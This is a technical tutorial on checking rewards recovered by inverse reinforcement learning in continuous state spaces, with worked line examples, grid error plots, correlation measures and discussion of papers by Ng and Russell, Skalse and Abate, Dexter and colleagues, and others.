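# Validating recovered reward functions in continuous state spaces

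## Why a learned reward cannot be checked one state at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to whatever happens, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from an agent's behaviour. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A reward for merging is hard to write by hand, since the driver has to match the speed of the traffic, keep behind one car and avoid cutting in too close in front of the next. Recordings of people merging are much easier to get. The survey also describes a helicopter that learned aerobatics from a reward that IRL had extracted from an expert pilot's flights.

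A learned reward in a continuous state space cannot be checked by comparing it with the true reward at every state, because the states cannot be listed. Even in a state space where they can be listed, whether the values are equal is the wrong test.

### States, policies and regret

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. The agent is in some state, takes an action, and lands in a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Those probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. One such step, written (s, a, s′), is a transition, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) gives it a number. A policy is a rule giving the agent's action in each state, or its probabilities over actions. To score a whole trajectory one adds up its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

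G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

This sum is called the return. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

The line example is small enough to work out by hand. The state is a point x between −1 and 1. At each step the agent chooses any point x′ on the same line as its next state and moves there immediately. The discount is 0.9 and the true reward is R = −x′², so the agent loses more the further from the middle it lands. The optimal policy goes to 0 and stays there, for a return of 0. The worst policy stays at one end and loses 1 at every step, for a return of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

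The true reward is the reward function that generated the demonstrations, or the one an experimenter takes as correct; many papers call it the ground truth. The recovered reward is the one the learning method infers. If someone means to act on a recovered reward, what matters is regret, the true return lost by following the policy that is best for the recovered reward instead of the one that is best for the true reward. On the line, if the best policy for the recovered reward stays at 0.5, it loses 0.25 per step, for a regret of 2.5. Arora and Doshi call nearly the same quantity "inverse learning error" and note the drawback that computing it requires both the true reward and the true dynamics.

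### No list to go down

In a finite state space, one can compare the learned reward with the true one entry by entry. A board of 25 squares with four moves has 100 pairs of square and move, so the two rewards fit in adjacent columns of a table. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the first paper to set out the IRL problem formally, used tables of this kind for finite state spaces. For infinite ones, it had to approximate the reward with a weighted sum of given features.

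A state that is a real number, or several real numbers, allows no such table. Suppose the states in a data set come from a probability density. The chance that a draw falls within some interval is the area under the density over that interval. A single point has no width, so the area is zero and so is the chance. Two logs made independently will therefore almost surely have no state in common. If one log carries the true reward and the other the recovered reward, no row in either has a partner. (Computers round their numbers, so exact coincidences do become possible, but with several coordinates at ordinary precision they hardly ever happen.)

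The line is one exception. Its optimal policy jumps to 0 and stays there, so a log of that policy contains the transition from 0 to 0 many times. These repeated rows help little because they all concern one point and provide no data about the rest of the line.

Dividing the space into cells makes it possible to list the reward in a table again, but, as Arora and Doshi point out, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 coordinates, an angle and a speed for each joint, so ten intervals per coordinate already give 10¹⁴ cells, not counting actions. Checking the reward at each cell's centre can also miss a narrow feature that lies elsewhere in the cell.

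### What the checker has of the true reward

How much of this matters in practice depends on the form in which the true reward is available.

In a simulated benchmark, the true reward is typically a few lines of code. The recovered reward is also a program, often a neural network. Both return a number for any transition, so comparing them does not require two logs that share a state. The difficulty is instead in choosing where to query the rewards and how to turn thousands of pairs of numbers into a verdict. The distribution of states or transitions used for the comparison is called the coverage distribution, and changing it can reverse the verdict.

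Sometimes the true reward is available only as scores that a person or an instrument logged at each step of a robot's run, and nobody can repeat the scoring. The recovered reward can be computed for each logged transition and compared with the logged score, but only along paths the robot took. If the robot turned right at some spot, the log has no score for turning left there. Regret usually can't be measured either, because the best policy for the recovered reward will generally go somewhere the log does not cover.

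For human drivers, there is no true reward to compare the learned one against. The motorway data that Arora and Doshi mention contain the trajectories of cars on entry ramps, but nothing about what the drivers wanted. The only option left is to withhold some of the demonstrations, train on the others, and see whether the learned policy takes the same actions as the withheld drivers. This tests how well the method predicts behaviour, which it can do without having the right reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is good enough for imitation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are concerned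 with using IRL to find out what a person prefers, and a reward that only reproduces the person's behaviour is not enough for that.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

Even with the code for both rewards and unlimited queries, checking that their values are equal would be the wrong test, because the values can differ in several ways without changing what an agent should do.

The simplest is positive scaling. Multiply every reward by 2 and every return doubles, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. A constant shift is nearly as simple. Adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every endless trajectory, which again favours no policy over any other. (A task that can end early is different: with an extra +1 for each step, an agent may gain by dragging things out.)

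Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family, potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. The individual rewards may change beyond recognition. Over a trajectory, though, the additions cancel. The first three steps contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀),

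since γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each occur once with a plus and once with a minus. After n steps what remains is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to nothing as n grows, and the whole effect of shaping on the return is to subtract Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose where it starts, so no policy gains on another. Boundedness comes for free in a finite world and for any continuous potential on the line. In a state space that stretches to infinity one has to check it. A constant shift, incidentally, is shaping with a constant potential, Φ = −c/(1 − γ).

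The cancellation does not depend on how the agent got from one state to the next, so shaping is harmless under any dynamics. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the environment, any transformation other than shaping and positive linear transformation can lead to suboptimal policies.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) studies S′-redistribution, a transformation that moves reward among the possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each state and action the same. This works only if the transition probabilities stay fixed. Suppose an action leads left or right with equal probability. One reward function gives 4 for left and 0 for right, and a rival swaps these values. Under both, the action is worth 2 on average and beats a safe alternative worth 1. If the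 odds change so that the action leads left nine times in ten, it is worth 3.6 under the original reward but only 0.4 under the rival, and an agent trained on the rival will switch to the safe alternative. In the extreme case, S′-redistribution can assign any reward to impossible transitions, and this has no effect until a change in the dynamics makes them possible.

| Change to the reward | Harmless if the dynamics change? | Harmless if the discount changes? |
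|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | yes | yes |
| Constant shift (endless tasks) | yes | yes |
| Potential shaping | yes | in general, no |
| S′-redistribution | in general, no | yes |

The dynamics column matters for anyone who learns a reward in a simulator and uses it on a real machine. Skalse and colleagues proved that S′-redistribution under the old dynamics leaves the reward essentially unconstrained under the new dynamics. Whatever expected rewards one chooses for the states and actions where the dynamics differ, some redistribution of the true reward produces them. Allowing only rewards that depend on the state and action, and not the next state, removes this ambiguity, because no two different rewards of that form are redistributions of each other. But Skalse and Abate caution that the restriction helps only if the true reward has that form.

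For finite states and actions, Skalse and Abate show that two rewards rank all policies identically, under given dynamics and a given discount, exactly when positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other. Having the same optimal policy is a weaker condition. On the line, for example, −x′² and −x′⁴ both have their optimum at 0, but they rank some other policies differently. Suppose one policy always goes to 0.5 and a second goes to 0 or 0.7 with equal probability. Under −x′², the second policy does slightly better, with an average loss of 0.245 a step against 0.25, while under −x′⁴ it loses about twice as much as the first. Skalse and colleagues point out that the full ranking matters in practice because reinforcement learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum, so the policy they produce depends on how the reward ranks suboptimal policies.

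### What behaviour can settle

Because of these equivalences, IRL can only narrow the reward down to a set of candidates, even with unlimited data. This limit is called partial identifiability. The simplest member of the set is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any demonstration because every policy is optimal under it. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing the problem.

The size of the set depends on what one assumes about the demonstrator. A perfect expert shows at best which actions are optimal in each state, but not how much better they are than the alternatives. An expert who makes mistakes can be more informative. Under a common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, the demonstrator takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. The frequency of each mistake then indicates how much worse it is than the best action,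 and Skalse and colleagues prove that such a policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. This assumes that the noise level is known. If it is not, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, since a noisier expert with larger rewards behaves just like a steadier one with smaller rewards. Even knowing the exact return of every possible trajectory from the starting states would not be enough to determine the reward. Another of their theorems shows that the reward could still be shaped with any potential that is zero at the start, and could take any value on transitions the agent can never reach.

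All of these results assume infinite data and a demonstrator who fits the method's model of behavior. Real demonstrations are few, and people are neither optimal nor Boltzmann-rational, so a recovered reward will usually contain errors as well as the harmless differences, and a useful check has to distinguish between them.

### Two rewards on the line

Reward A differs from the true reward only by scaling and shaping. With the potential Φ(x) = 5x,

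A = 2R + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) = −2x′² + 4.5x′ − 5x.

The values of A are very different from those of R. For a jump from −1 to 1, R is −1 and A is 7.5; for the jump back, R is again −1 and A is −11.5. Under A, going from 0 to 1 and back is worse than staying at 0, even though the first step has a reward of 2.5 and staying has a reward of 0. The step back has a reward of −5, or −4.5 after discounting, so the round trip totals −2, twice its total of −1 under R. Because the sum telescopes, the return under A for every trajectory is twice the return under R, minus 5x₀. The best policy for A is therefore to go to 0 and stay there, and the regret of A is zero.

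This holds at γ = 0.9, the discount used in the shaping term. An agent that plans on reward A with a discount of 0.5 settles at x = 0.5, and one that plans with 0.99 settles at about −0.11. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a method cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping at one discount, the rewards it recovers are not guaranteed to give the right optimal policies at any other discount, however close, except in environments where actions make no difference.

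Reward B is +10 when x′ lies between 0.84 and 0.86, a band that covers 1% of the line, and equals R everywhere else. An agent that follows the best policy for B goes straight to the band and stays there, collecting 10 a step under B. The true reward at the centre of the band is −0.85², so the agent loses about 0.72 a step under R, and its regret is about 7.2 out of a maximum of 10 on this line.

Arora and Doshi warn of both cases in general terms: a direct comparison of rewards can reject a reward that leads to the right behaviour, and two rewards that agree nearly everywhere can produce very different behaviour. A better way of averaging the differences does not solve this. Skalse and Abate observe that scaling down a reward and its exact opposite can make the distance between them arbitrarily small. On the line, 0.001R and −0.001R never differ by more than 0.002, but the best policy for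 one is the worst for the other.

Comparing the rewards only where the expert went would be no better. The expert on the line goes from its starting point x₀ to 0 and stays there. For the first step, R and B are zero and A is −5x₀. For the step from 0 to 0, all three are zero. So B matches the true reward along the expert's path, and only A differs from it. But the demonstrations don't support B, since an agent pursuing it would have gone to 0.85. B represents the kind of fitting error that a flexible function can leave in a region no demonstration entered. Any learning method would fail to detect this error if its search for the best policy under B missed the band.

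## Plotting reward error on a grid: mountain car and small continuous worlds

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already contains two ways of checking a recovered reward in a continuous space, which are to plot it and look at its shape, or to compare the policies that the recovered and true rewards lead to. One of its test problems was mountain car, in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. The engine is too weak to climb straight up, so the car must first back up the left slope to gain speed. In the current version, described in Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, full throttle changes the velocity by 0.001 per step, while gravity changes it by up to 0.0025. The state is a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. The reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal.

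Ng and Russell represented the recovered reward as a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped bumps along the position axis, and the algorithm chose the weights. With a reward of this form, the return of any fixed policy is a weighted sum with the same weights. Requiring the expert's action in a state to be at least as good as an alternative therefore gives a linear inequality in 26 unknowns, which standard software handles easily. A continuous space has infinitely many states, and so infinitely many inequalities, but the algorithm imposes them only at a finite sample of states. Errors between the sampled points can therefore be missed during fitting as well as during a later check.

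The fitted reward depends only on position, so a single curve shows all of it. The true reward is a flat line at −1, and Ng and Russell judged by eye that the fitted curve had nearly the same shape. Shaz-5 repeated the experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and also reported that the fitted reward captures the structure of the true one, but gave no error figure.

The other continuous problem was a unit square in which the agent moves 0.2 up, down, left or right, after which random noise shifts each coordinate by up to 0.1. The true reward is 1 in the top right corner, where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. Ng and Russell compared the best policy for the recovered reward with the best policy for the true reward, using the share of the square where the two chose different actions and their returns under the true reward. The policies still disagreed on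 a small part of the square when their returns had become statistically indistinguishable. This is unsurprising, since an agent that has to go both up and right can often do so in either order without reducing its return.

### How to make an error plot

An error plot puts numbers on the comparison of shapes. There are four steps.

1. Choose a grid: evenly spaced values for each coordinate, in every combination. If the reward depends on the next state as well as the current one, the grid needs coordinates for both.
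2. Evaluate the true reward Rᵢ and the recovered reward R̂ᵢ at every grid point i.
3. Align the two. The recovered reward has an arbitrary scale and, in an endless task, an arbitrary offset, so find the numbers a and b that minimise Σ(Rᵢ − aR̂ᵢ − b)². The solution is a = cov(R, R̂)/var(R̂) and b = mean(R) − a·mean(R̂). A negative a would turn the recovered reward upside down, so in that case set a to 0.
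4. Plot the residuals eᵢ = Rᵢ − aR̂ᵢ − b, as a curve for one coordinate or a heat map for two. The sum of their squares, divided by the sum of squares of R around its own mean, is the share of the variance that the recovered reward leaves unexplained.

In mountain car, the third step can hide a wrong reward. The true reward is −1 everywhere before the goal, so if the grid covers only those states, a = 0 and b = −1 fit any recovered reward perfectly. Even a reward of +1 per step, which would train the car to avoid the goal, shows zero error everywhere on the plot. Because the task ends at the goal, adding a constant to the reward can change the optimal policy, so b should stay at 0. With only a positive scale to fit, the reward of +1 leaves a residual of −1 at every point.

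The line example shows two further problems. Reward B, the harmful one, differs from the true reward R = −x′² only in a narrow band around 0.85. A grid of 21 points from −1 to 1 has a spacing of 0.1, so the points nearest the band are 0.8 and 0.9. B equals R at both, so the alignment gives a = 1 and b = 0 and the plot shows no error.

Reward A, which is harmless, fares much worse. It is −2x′² + 4.5x′ − 5x, so the grid has to cover both the start x and the landing point x′, giving 21 × 21 = 441 points. Over these points A has a variance of 17.0, but only 0.43 comes from −2x′², the part that matters. The rest comes from the two linear terms, which are due to potential shaping. Least squares therefore gives a scale a of about 0.013, where the right scale would be 0.5. After alignment, A leaves 97.5% of the variance of R unexplained, and the error plot looks much like a plot of R. Refining the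 grid does not help, because the unexplained share tends to 97.7%.

A finer grid does expose B. To be sure of hitting a band 0.02 wide wherever it lies, the points must be no more than 0.02 apart, which takes about 100 points. A grid of 41 points happens to have one at exactly 0.85, but it would miss the band if it were 0.02 further to the right. Dividing the line into 100 cells and evaluating both rewards at the centres puts one point in the band, and the unexplained share for B rises from 0 to 97.8%.

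On the fine grid, the harmful reward and the harmless one get practically the same score, partly because the alignment minimises squared residuals. A single value of 10 among values between −1 and 0 reduces a to about 0.04, so the aligned B is nearly flat and the error spreads over the whole line. Minimising the sum of absolute residuals instead leaves a at 1 and b at 0, which confines the error to the cell containing the 10. This change doesn't help with A, whose shaping terms affect nearly every point.

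### Average error on three grids

*Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dong and Wang, 2024) uses Ng and Russell's continuous square to test a method for demonstrations that contain mistakes. The method looks for the policy closest to the observed one among those that are optimal under some reward. It can also infer unknown transition probabilities, actions or states, which is what "generalized" refers to.

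They divided the square into 10 × 10, 20 × 20 and 30 × 30 cells and treated all positions within a cell as one state. To estimate the dynamics, they simulated every action in every cell 1,000 times. The recovered reward was again a sum of Gaussian bumps, 25 of them on the coarsest grid and 225 on the finest. For the mistakes, they changed the expert's action to "down", which is never right in this task, in up to four cells. They measured the average absolute difference between the true and the recovered reward over all cells:

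| Grid | Bumps | No noisy cells | 2 noisy cells | 4 noisy cells | Reward of zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 25 | 0.1563 | 0.1563 | 0.1571 | 0.04 |
| 20 × 20 | 100 | 0.0955 | 0.1169 | 0.1383 | 0.04 |
| 30 × 30 | 225 | 0.0799 | 0.0962 | 0.1074 | 0.04 |

The last column is simple arithmetic, not a result from Dong and Wang. The rewarded corner covers 4% of the square, so a reward of zero everywhere is wrong by 1 on 4% of the cells and right on the rest. This all-zero reward scores better than every reward the method recovered, although it carries no information about the task. Yet Dong and Wang also plotted the recovered rewards for two noisy cells, and they judged that all three match the structure of the true reward.

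Both can be true, because the average is a poor measure here. Dong and Wang do not describe aligning the scale or offset of the rewards before taking the difference. In an endless task, a recovered reward that was exactly right except for an extra 0.08 everywhere would lead to perfect behaviour, but its average error would be 0.08, twice that of the empty reward. The errors in the table may be harmless offsets like this or bumps in the wrong places, and the average does not distinguish them. Comparing policies, as Ng and Russell did on the same square, would have. Dong and Wang report such a comparison for their discrete 5 × 5 world, where the method recovered an optimal policy every time, but for the continuous world they give only the average error.

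More mistakes in the demonstrations raise the error. Going from zero to four noisy cells increases it by 45% on the middle grid and 34% on the finest. On the coarsest grid, the error doesn't change until the fourth noisy cell is added. If the noisy cells are the first ones in row order, as in the discrete experiment, they all lie along the bottom edge, far from the reward. Mistakes near the rewarded corner might raise the error more.

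Dong and Wang attribute the lower error on finer grids to relative noise: four wrong cells are 4% of the coarsest grid but less than half a percent of the finest. This can't be the main reason, because the error halves even with no noisy cells. Finer grids also come with more bumps, which can fit the sharp edge of the rewarded corner more closely, and their smaller cells make the dynamics more accurate. For example, an agent that moves right from a horizontal position of 0.6 lands between 0.7 and 0.9, so it has a 50% chance of passing 0.8. From 0.7 it is certain to pass. On the coarsest grid these two positions are the edges of one cell, which the model treats as a single state even though the chance of passing differs by 50 percentage points across it. On the finest grid, where cells are a third as wide, the difference is 17 points. An experiment that varied the grid and kept the bumps fixed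 would show how much each contributes.

The benchmark also suits all three grids because each has a cell boundary at exactly 0.8. If the rewarded corner had started at 0.75, some cells in the coarsest grid would have been only partly inside it, and no single value per cell could have matched the true reward there.

### From grid points to every point

Checking grid points supports a conclusion about the states between them only if the difference between the true and the recovered reward is smooth. Suppose this difference changes by at most L per unit of distance. If it is zero at grid points 0.1 apart, then it is at most 0.05L anywhere, since no state is further than 0.05 from a grid point. If the error is at most ε everywhere, the policy favoured by the recovered reward loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in return, because the recovered reward can overrate that policy by ε per step and underrate the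 truly best one by as much. On the line, with γ = 0.9, the regret is therefore at most L. Regret there cannot exceed 10 in any case, so the grid of 21 points tightens the bound only if L is below 10. B's band has vertical sides, so it has no finite L. Even if the sides sloped over a distance of 0.01, L would be over 1,000.

The value of L cannot come from the grid itself. For a reward made of Gaussian bumps, L follows from their widths and weights. If the 26 bumps of the mountain-car reward are spaced evenly over the position range, they are 0.072 apart, and bumps about that wide cannot combine into a much narrower spike. A neural network has no such built-in limit on how narrow its features can be, and bounds calculated from its weights are usually far too loose to help.

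Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, applied this reasoning to a different quantity. Their states are also the points from −1 to 1, but the agent has a finite set of actions with random outcomes, and the reward depends only on the state. Their algorithm is given the expert's action in every state but not the dynamics. It can sample the next state for any state and action, and it uses these samples to estimate the dynamics as a sum of k × k products of basis functions, such as sines and cosines.

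For each state s and each alternative action, the gap is the return from the expert's action minus the return from taking the alternative once and then following the expert. The expert is strictly optimal exactly when every gap is positive. Like the returns in Ng and Russell's method, the gap is linear in the reward's weights. The algorithm spreads about 2/c points over the interval, so that every state is within c of one of them, and requires a gap of at least 1 at each point. It then chooses the reward that meets this requirement and whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values.

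The proof that the gap stays positive between the points is short if the estimated dynamics are exact. For rewards whose absolute weights sum to 1, ρ bounds how fast the gap can change with the state, and β is a gap that at least one of these rewards achieves at every state. Dividing that reward by β raises its gap to at least 1 everywhere, so it satisfies all of the algorithm's constraints. Of the rewards that satisfy them, the algorithm chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, so that sum is at most 1/β and the gap changes at a rate of at most ρ/β. Within a distance c of a covering point, the gap is therefore at least 1 − cρ/β, which is positive whenever cρ < β. Errors in the estimated dynamics reduce this margin, but Dexter and colleagues show that the gap stays positive for an estimation error of up to (β − cρ)/2.

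In one experiment, c is 0.05 and β is 1/26.5. This gives 40 covering points, and the guarantee requires ρ to be below about 0.75.

This certifies only that the expert's action is the best one under the recovered reward. The algorithm never uses the true reward. On the line, −x² and −x⁴ would both pass such a check, although they rank some policies differently. A reward of zero everywhere would fail because all its gaps are zero. B would also fail if the covering points or the smoothness condition detected the band. This is a much better test of behaviour than the error plot, which B passes on a coarse grid and A fails on any grid. But the gap depends on the dynamics and the discount, so the certificate no longer applies when either changes.

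The requirement of a strictly positive gap is also more restrictive in a continuous space than it looks. In the unit square, the best action is "up" in some regions and "right" in others. The return from each action changes gradually with position, so on the border between two such regions the actions are equally good, the gap is zero, and no positive β exists. Dexter and colleagues assume, as Ng and Russell did for finite spaces, that the expert takes the same action in every state. This assumption loses no generality in a finite space, because one can relabel the actions state by state. In a continuous space, relabelling makes the dynamics of each relabelled action jump at the border, which breaks the smoothness that the proof relies on. The guarantee therefore fits tasks in which one action is best everywhere, or in which the dynamics themselves jump where the best action changes.

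The formula requires about 74 billion sampled transitions for each action, assuming β from the experiment above, a cover fine enough that cρ is half of β, five basis functions, three actions, a 5% chance of failure, and a dynamics term (γΔ in the theorem) of 0.25. Dexter and colleagues tested how the failure rate depends on the sample size n in 240 trials on randomly generated problems. Plotting the logarithm of one over the failure rate against n/k² gave a straight line, as predicted. However, the theorem requires Δ, a bound on the coefficients of the dynamics, to be less than 1/(2γ), which is 0.71 at the experiment's discount of 0.7. They list a value of 1.45. If Δ means the same thing in both places, the experiment supports the formula's pattern in a region where the theorem does not guarantee it.

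Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. In *Randomized Algorithms and PAC Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Spaces*, Kamoutsi and colleagues (2024) allow continuous actions as well as states and draw the points for the check at random instead of spacing them evenly. They bound the number of samples needed to find, with high probability, a reward under which the expert is close to optimal. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) score a reward by how far the expert falls short of the best possible return under it. If the rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, the number of samples needed to estimate this score does not grow with the number of states. A reward of zero everywhere still gets a perfect score. Kamoutsi and colleagues exclude such rewards with a normalisation condition. Like Dexter and colleagues,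 both papers guarantee how well the expert does under the recovered reward, but not how close that reward is to the true one.

### The cost of more coordinates

Finding B's band on the line takes 100 grid points. Finding a cube-shaped region of the same width in d dimensions takes 100ᵈ, or 10²⁸ for the 14 coordinates of a seven-jointed robot arm. The number of covering points that Dexter and colleagues need also grows exponentially with dimension. They doubt that any method can avoid this growth in general, since it already occurs in finite spaces.

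Dexter and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the coordinates fall into small groups that move independently. They can then solve a separate problem for each group and add up the recovered rewards. If each joint of the arm were its own group, with an angle and a speed, seven grids of 10,000 points would be enough. In a real arm, swinging the shoulder also moves the elbow, so the assumption does not hold exactly. A sum of separate rewards also cannot represent a goal that involves several joints at once, such as keeping the hand level. Dexter and colleagues leave open how limiting the assumption is in practice.

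### Simplifying the reward before plotting

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, offer a solution to the problem with A. Before plotting a learned reward, they replace it with an equivalent one that is easier to read. They search for the shaping potential that makes the reward simplest by some measure, such as having as many values near zero as possible. They wanted to help people understand a learned reward when there is no true one to compare it with, but the same idea works for error plots if one simplifies both rewards in the same way.

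The line example is easiest to work out by hand if "simplest" means having the smallest mean square over the grid of pairs (x, x′). The best potential then turns the true reward, −x′², into −0.55x′² − 0.50x² plus a constant. This looks no simpler, but the purpose is comparison. Starting from A, the search removes the linear terms and ends at exactly twice this expression, because A and 2R differ only by shaping and therefore have the same set of equivalent rewards. Alignment with a = 0.5 then leaves no error. The table gives the share of the variance left unexplained after a least-squares alignment.

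| Reward and treatment | 21 points per coordinate | 100 points per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A (harmless), as it stands | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| A, after simplifying both rewards | 0% | 0% |
| B (harmful), as it stands | 0% | 97.8% |
| B, after simplifying both rewards | 0% | 97.8% |

Only simplification combined with the fine grid accepts A and rejects B. It also takes the most computation, because shaping involves the next state as well as the current one and the grid must cover both. That requires 10,000 points for the line and 100²ᵈ in d dimensions if any transition can occur. Jenner and Gleave's choice of measure matters more to a human reader than to the alignment. A potential that produces many zeros may make the plot easy to read for a task with a single goal but confusing for a task like the line, where the true reward varies everywhere.

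When the input is a camera image or a long list of sensor readings, a grid is not feasible and the reward cannot be plotted directly. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) instead examined learned rewards one input at a time. They used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, where a small change would alter the reward most. They also used counterfactual inputs, which change a single feature, for example by moving or erasing an object, to show how the reward responds. Michaud and colleagues found that some learned rewards relied on incidental features of the environment, and that saliency methods often highlighted changes in the reward that did not matter. On the line, the slope of A with respect to the starting point x is −5 everywhere, so a saliency map would mark x as important even though x has no bearing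 on where the agent should go. Inspecting single inputs can also miss errors. B and the true reward have the same value and slope at x′ = 0.5, so an inspector would have to try an input inside the band to notice any difference.

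## Comparing rewards on sampled states: correlation, ranking and coverage

A grid with 100 points per coordinate is out of reach for a robot arm, but a few thousand random draws cost about the same in 14 dimensions as in one. The common check for larger problems therefore uses a sample instead of a grid:

1. Choose a coverage distribution and draw n states, state-action pairs or transitions from it.
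2. Evaluate the true reward Rᵢ and the recovered reward R̂ᵢ on every draw i.
3. Reduce the n pairs of numbers to a measure of agreement.

### Four measures of agreement

Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

r = cov(R, R̂) / (sd(R) · sd(R̂)).

The correlation r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Multiplying R̂ by a positive number or adding a constant leaves r unchanged, so the alignment step of the error plot is unnecessary. When r is positive, that alignment leaves a share 1 − r² of the variance unexplained. If either reward is constant over the sample, r is undefined. The reward of zero everywhere, which had the lowest average error in Dong and Wang's square, therefore gets no score. But recovered rewards in mountain car also get no score if the sample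 doesn't include the goal, because the true reward is then −1 throughout the sample.

Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of draw i and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Any increasing transformation of R̂ leaves ρ unchanged, but some change what an agent should do. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in two steps with a reward of −1 each or in one step with a reward of −3. A recovered reward that replaces −3 with −1.5 still ranks all the steps correctly, so ρ = 1, but it makes the single step the better route.

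Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of draws that both rewards put in the same order. It ignores the size of the differences. Top-share agreement takes, say, the top 10% of draws under each reward and gives the share that the two groups have in common. It ignores the order within the top group and everything below it.

On the line, the true reward is R = −x′², reward A is the harmless one with scaling and shaping, and reward B is the harmful one with a spike of 10 in a narrow band around 0.85. With the start x and the landing point x′ both drawn uniformly, a very large sample gives these values:

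| Measure | Unrelated rewards | A (harmless) | B (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Spearman | 0 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Pairs in the same order | 50% | 54% | 98% |
| Overlap of the top 10% | 10% | 4% | 90% |
| Overlap of the top 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

No row gives grounds for accepting A and rejecting B, and B scores clearly better in three of the five. B's Spearman correlation is high because only 1% of the draws land in the band. Those draws jump from near the bottom of the ranking to the top, while every other draw moves down by at most one percentile. The top 10% under R are the landing points within 0.1 of the middle. Under B, the band makes up a tenth of the top 10% and the points nearest the middle make up the rest, so the overlap is 90%. The overlap falls to zero only when the top group is as small as the band.

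### How many draws it takes to find a spike

These are the values for unlimited draws. In a finite sample, B differs from R only if at least one draw lands in the band. Each uniform draw has a 1% chance of landing there, so the probability that all n draws miss is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 draws. It takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of at least one hit.

If all the draws miss the band, B gets a perfect score on every measure. With 100 draws, this happens in 37% of samples, and the Pearson correlation of B is then exactly 1. In another 37%, exactly one draw hits the band and the correlation is about 0.15. With more hits, it is around zero or slightly negative. The mean over many samples is about 0.4, which hardly any single sample produces. Someone who repeats the check with several random seeds should look at the individual results, because the mean looks like mediocre agreement but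 comes from a mixture of perfect scores and failures.

Finding a region of probability p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p random draws. This formula doesn't include the number of coordinates, so sampling can find widespread errors with far fewer points than a grid. It is no better than a grid for errors confined to a small region. For example, a region that covers 1% of the range of each of 14 coordinates has a probability of 10⁻²⁸ under uniform sampling, so finding it would take about 3 × 10²⁸ draws.

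### Correlations in control tasks

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports Pearson and Spearman correlations for nine IRL methods on six simulated tasks. Three are mazes, and the others involve a kitchen robot, a T-shaped block to push into place and a robot hand holding a pen. The paper's own method, LFIRL, has the highest correlation on five of the six tasks by each measure, with averages of 0.77 (Pearson) and 0.85 (Spearman). The lowest averages among the nine methods are 0.47 and 0.54, respectively.

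Which method scores best sometimes depends on the measure. On the block-pushing task, the rival method DIFO scores higher than LFIRL on Pearson correlation (0.83 against 0.72) but slightly lower on Spearman (0.79 against 0.81). Another method, CLARE, scores 0.51 on Pearson and 0.79 on Spearman on the same task, so its reward puts the samples in roughly the right order but gets the sizes of the differences wrong.

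It is harder to say how far a correlation of 0.77 is from perfect recovery, because of how LFIRL works. It first fits a generative model to the expert's actions, which gives the direction in which a small change would make an action more typical of the expert. If the expert is Boltzmann rational, and so takes better actions more often, a small change in this direction also increases the action's long-term value. Combining these directions gives the value of each action relative to the others in the same state, but leaves one unknown number per state, b(s). Changing b adds b(s) − γb(s′) to the reward of a transition, which is potential shaping with Φ = −b.

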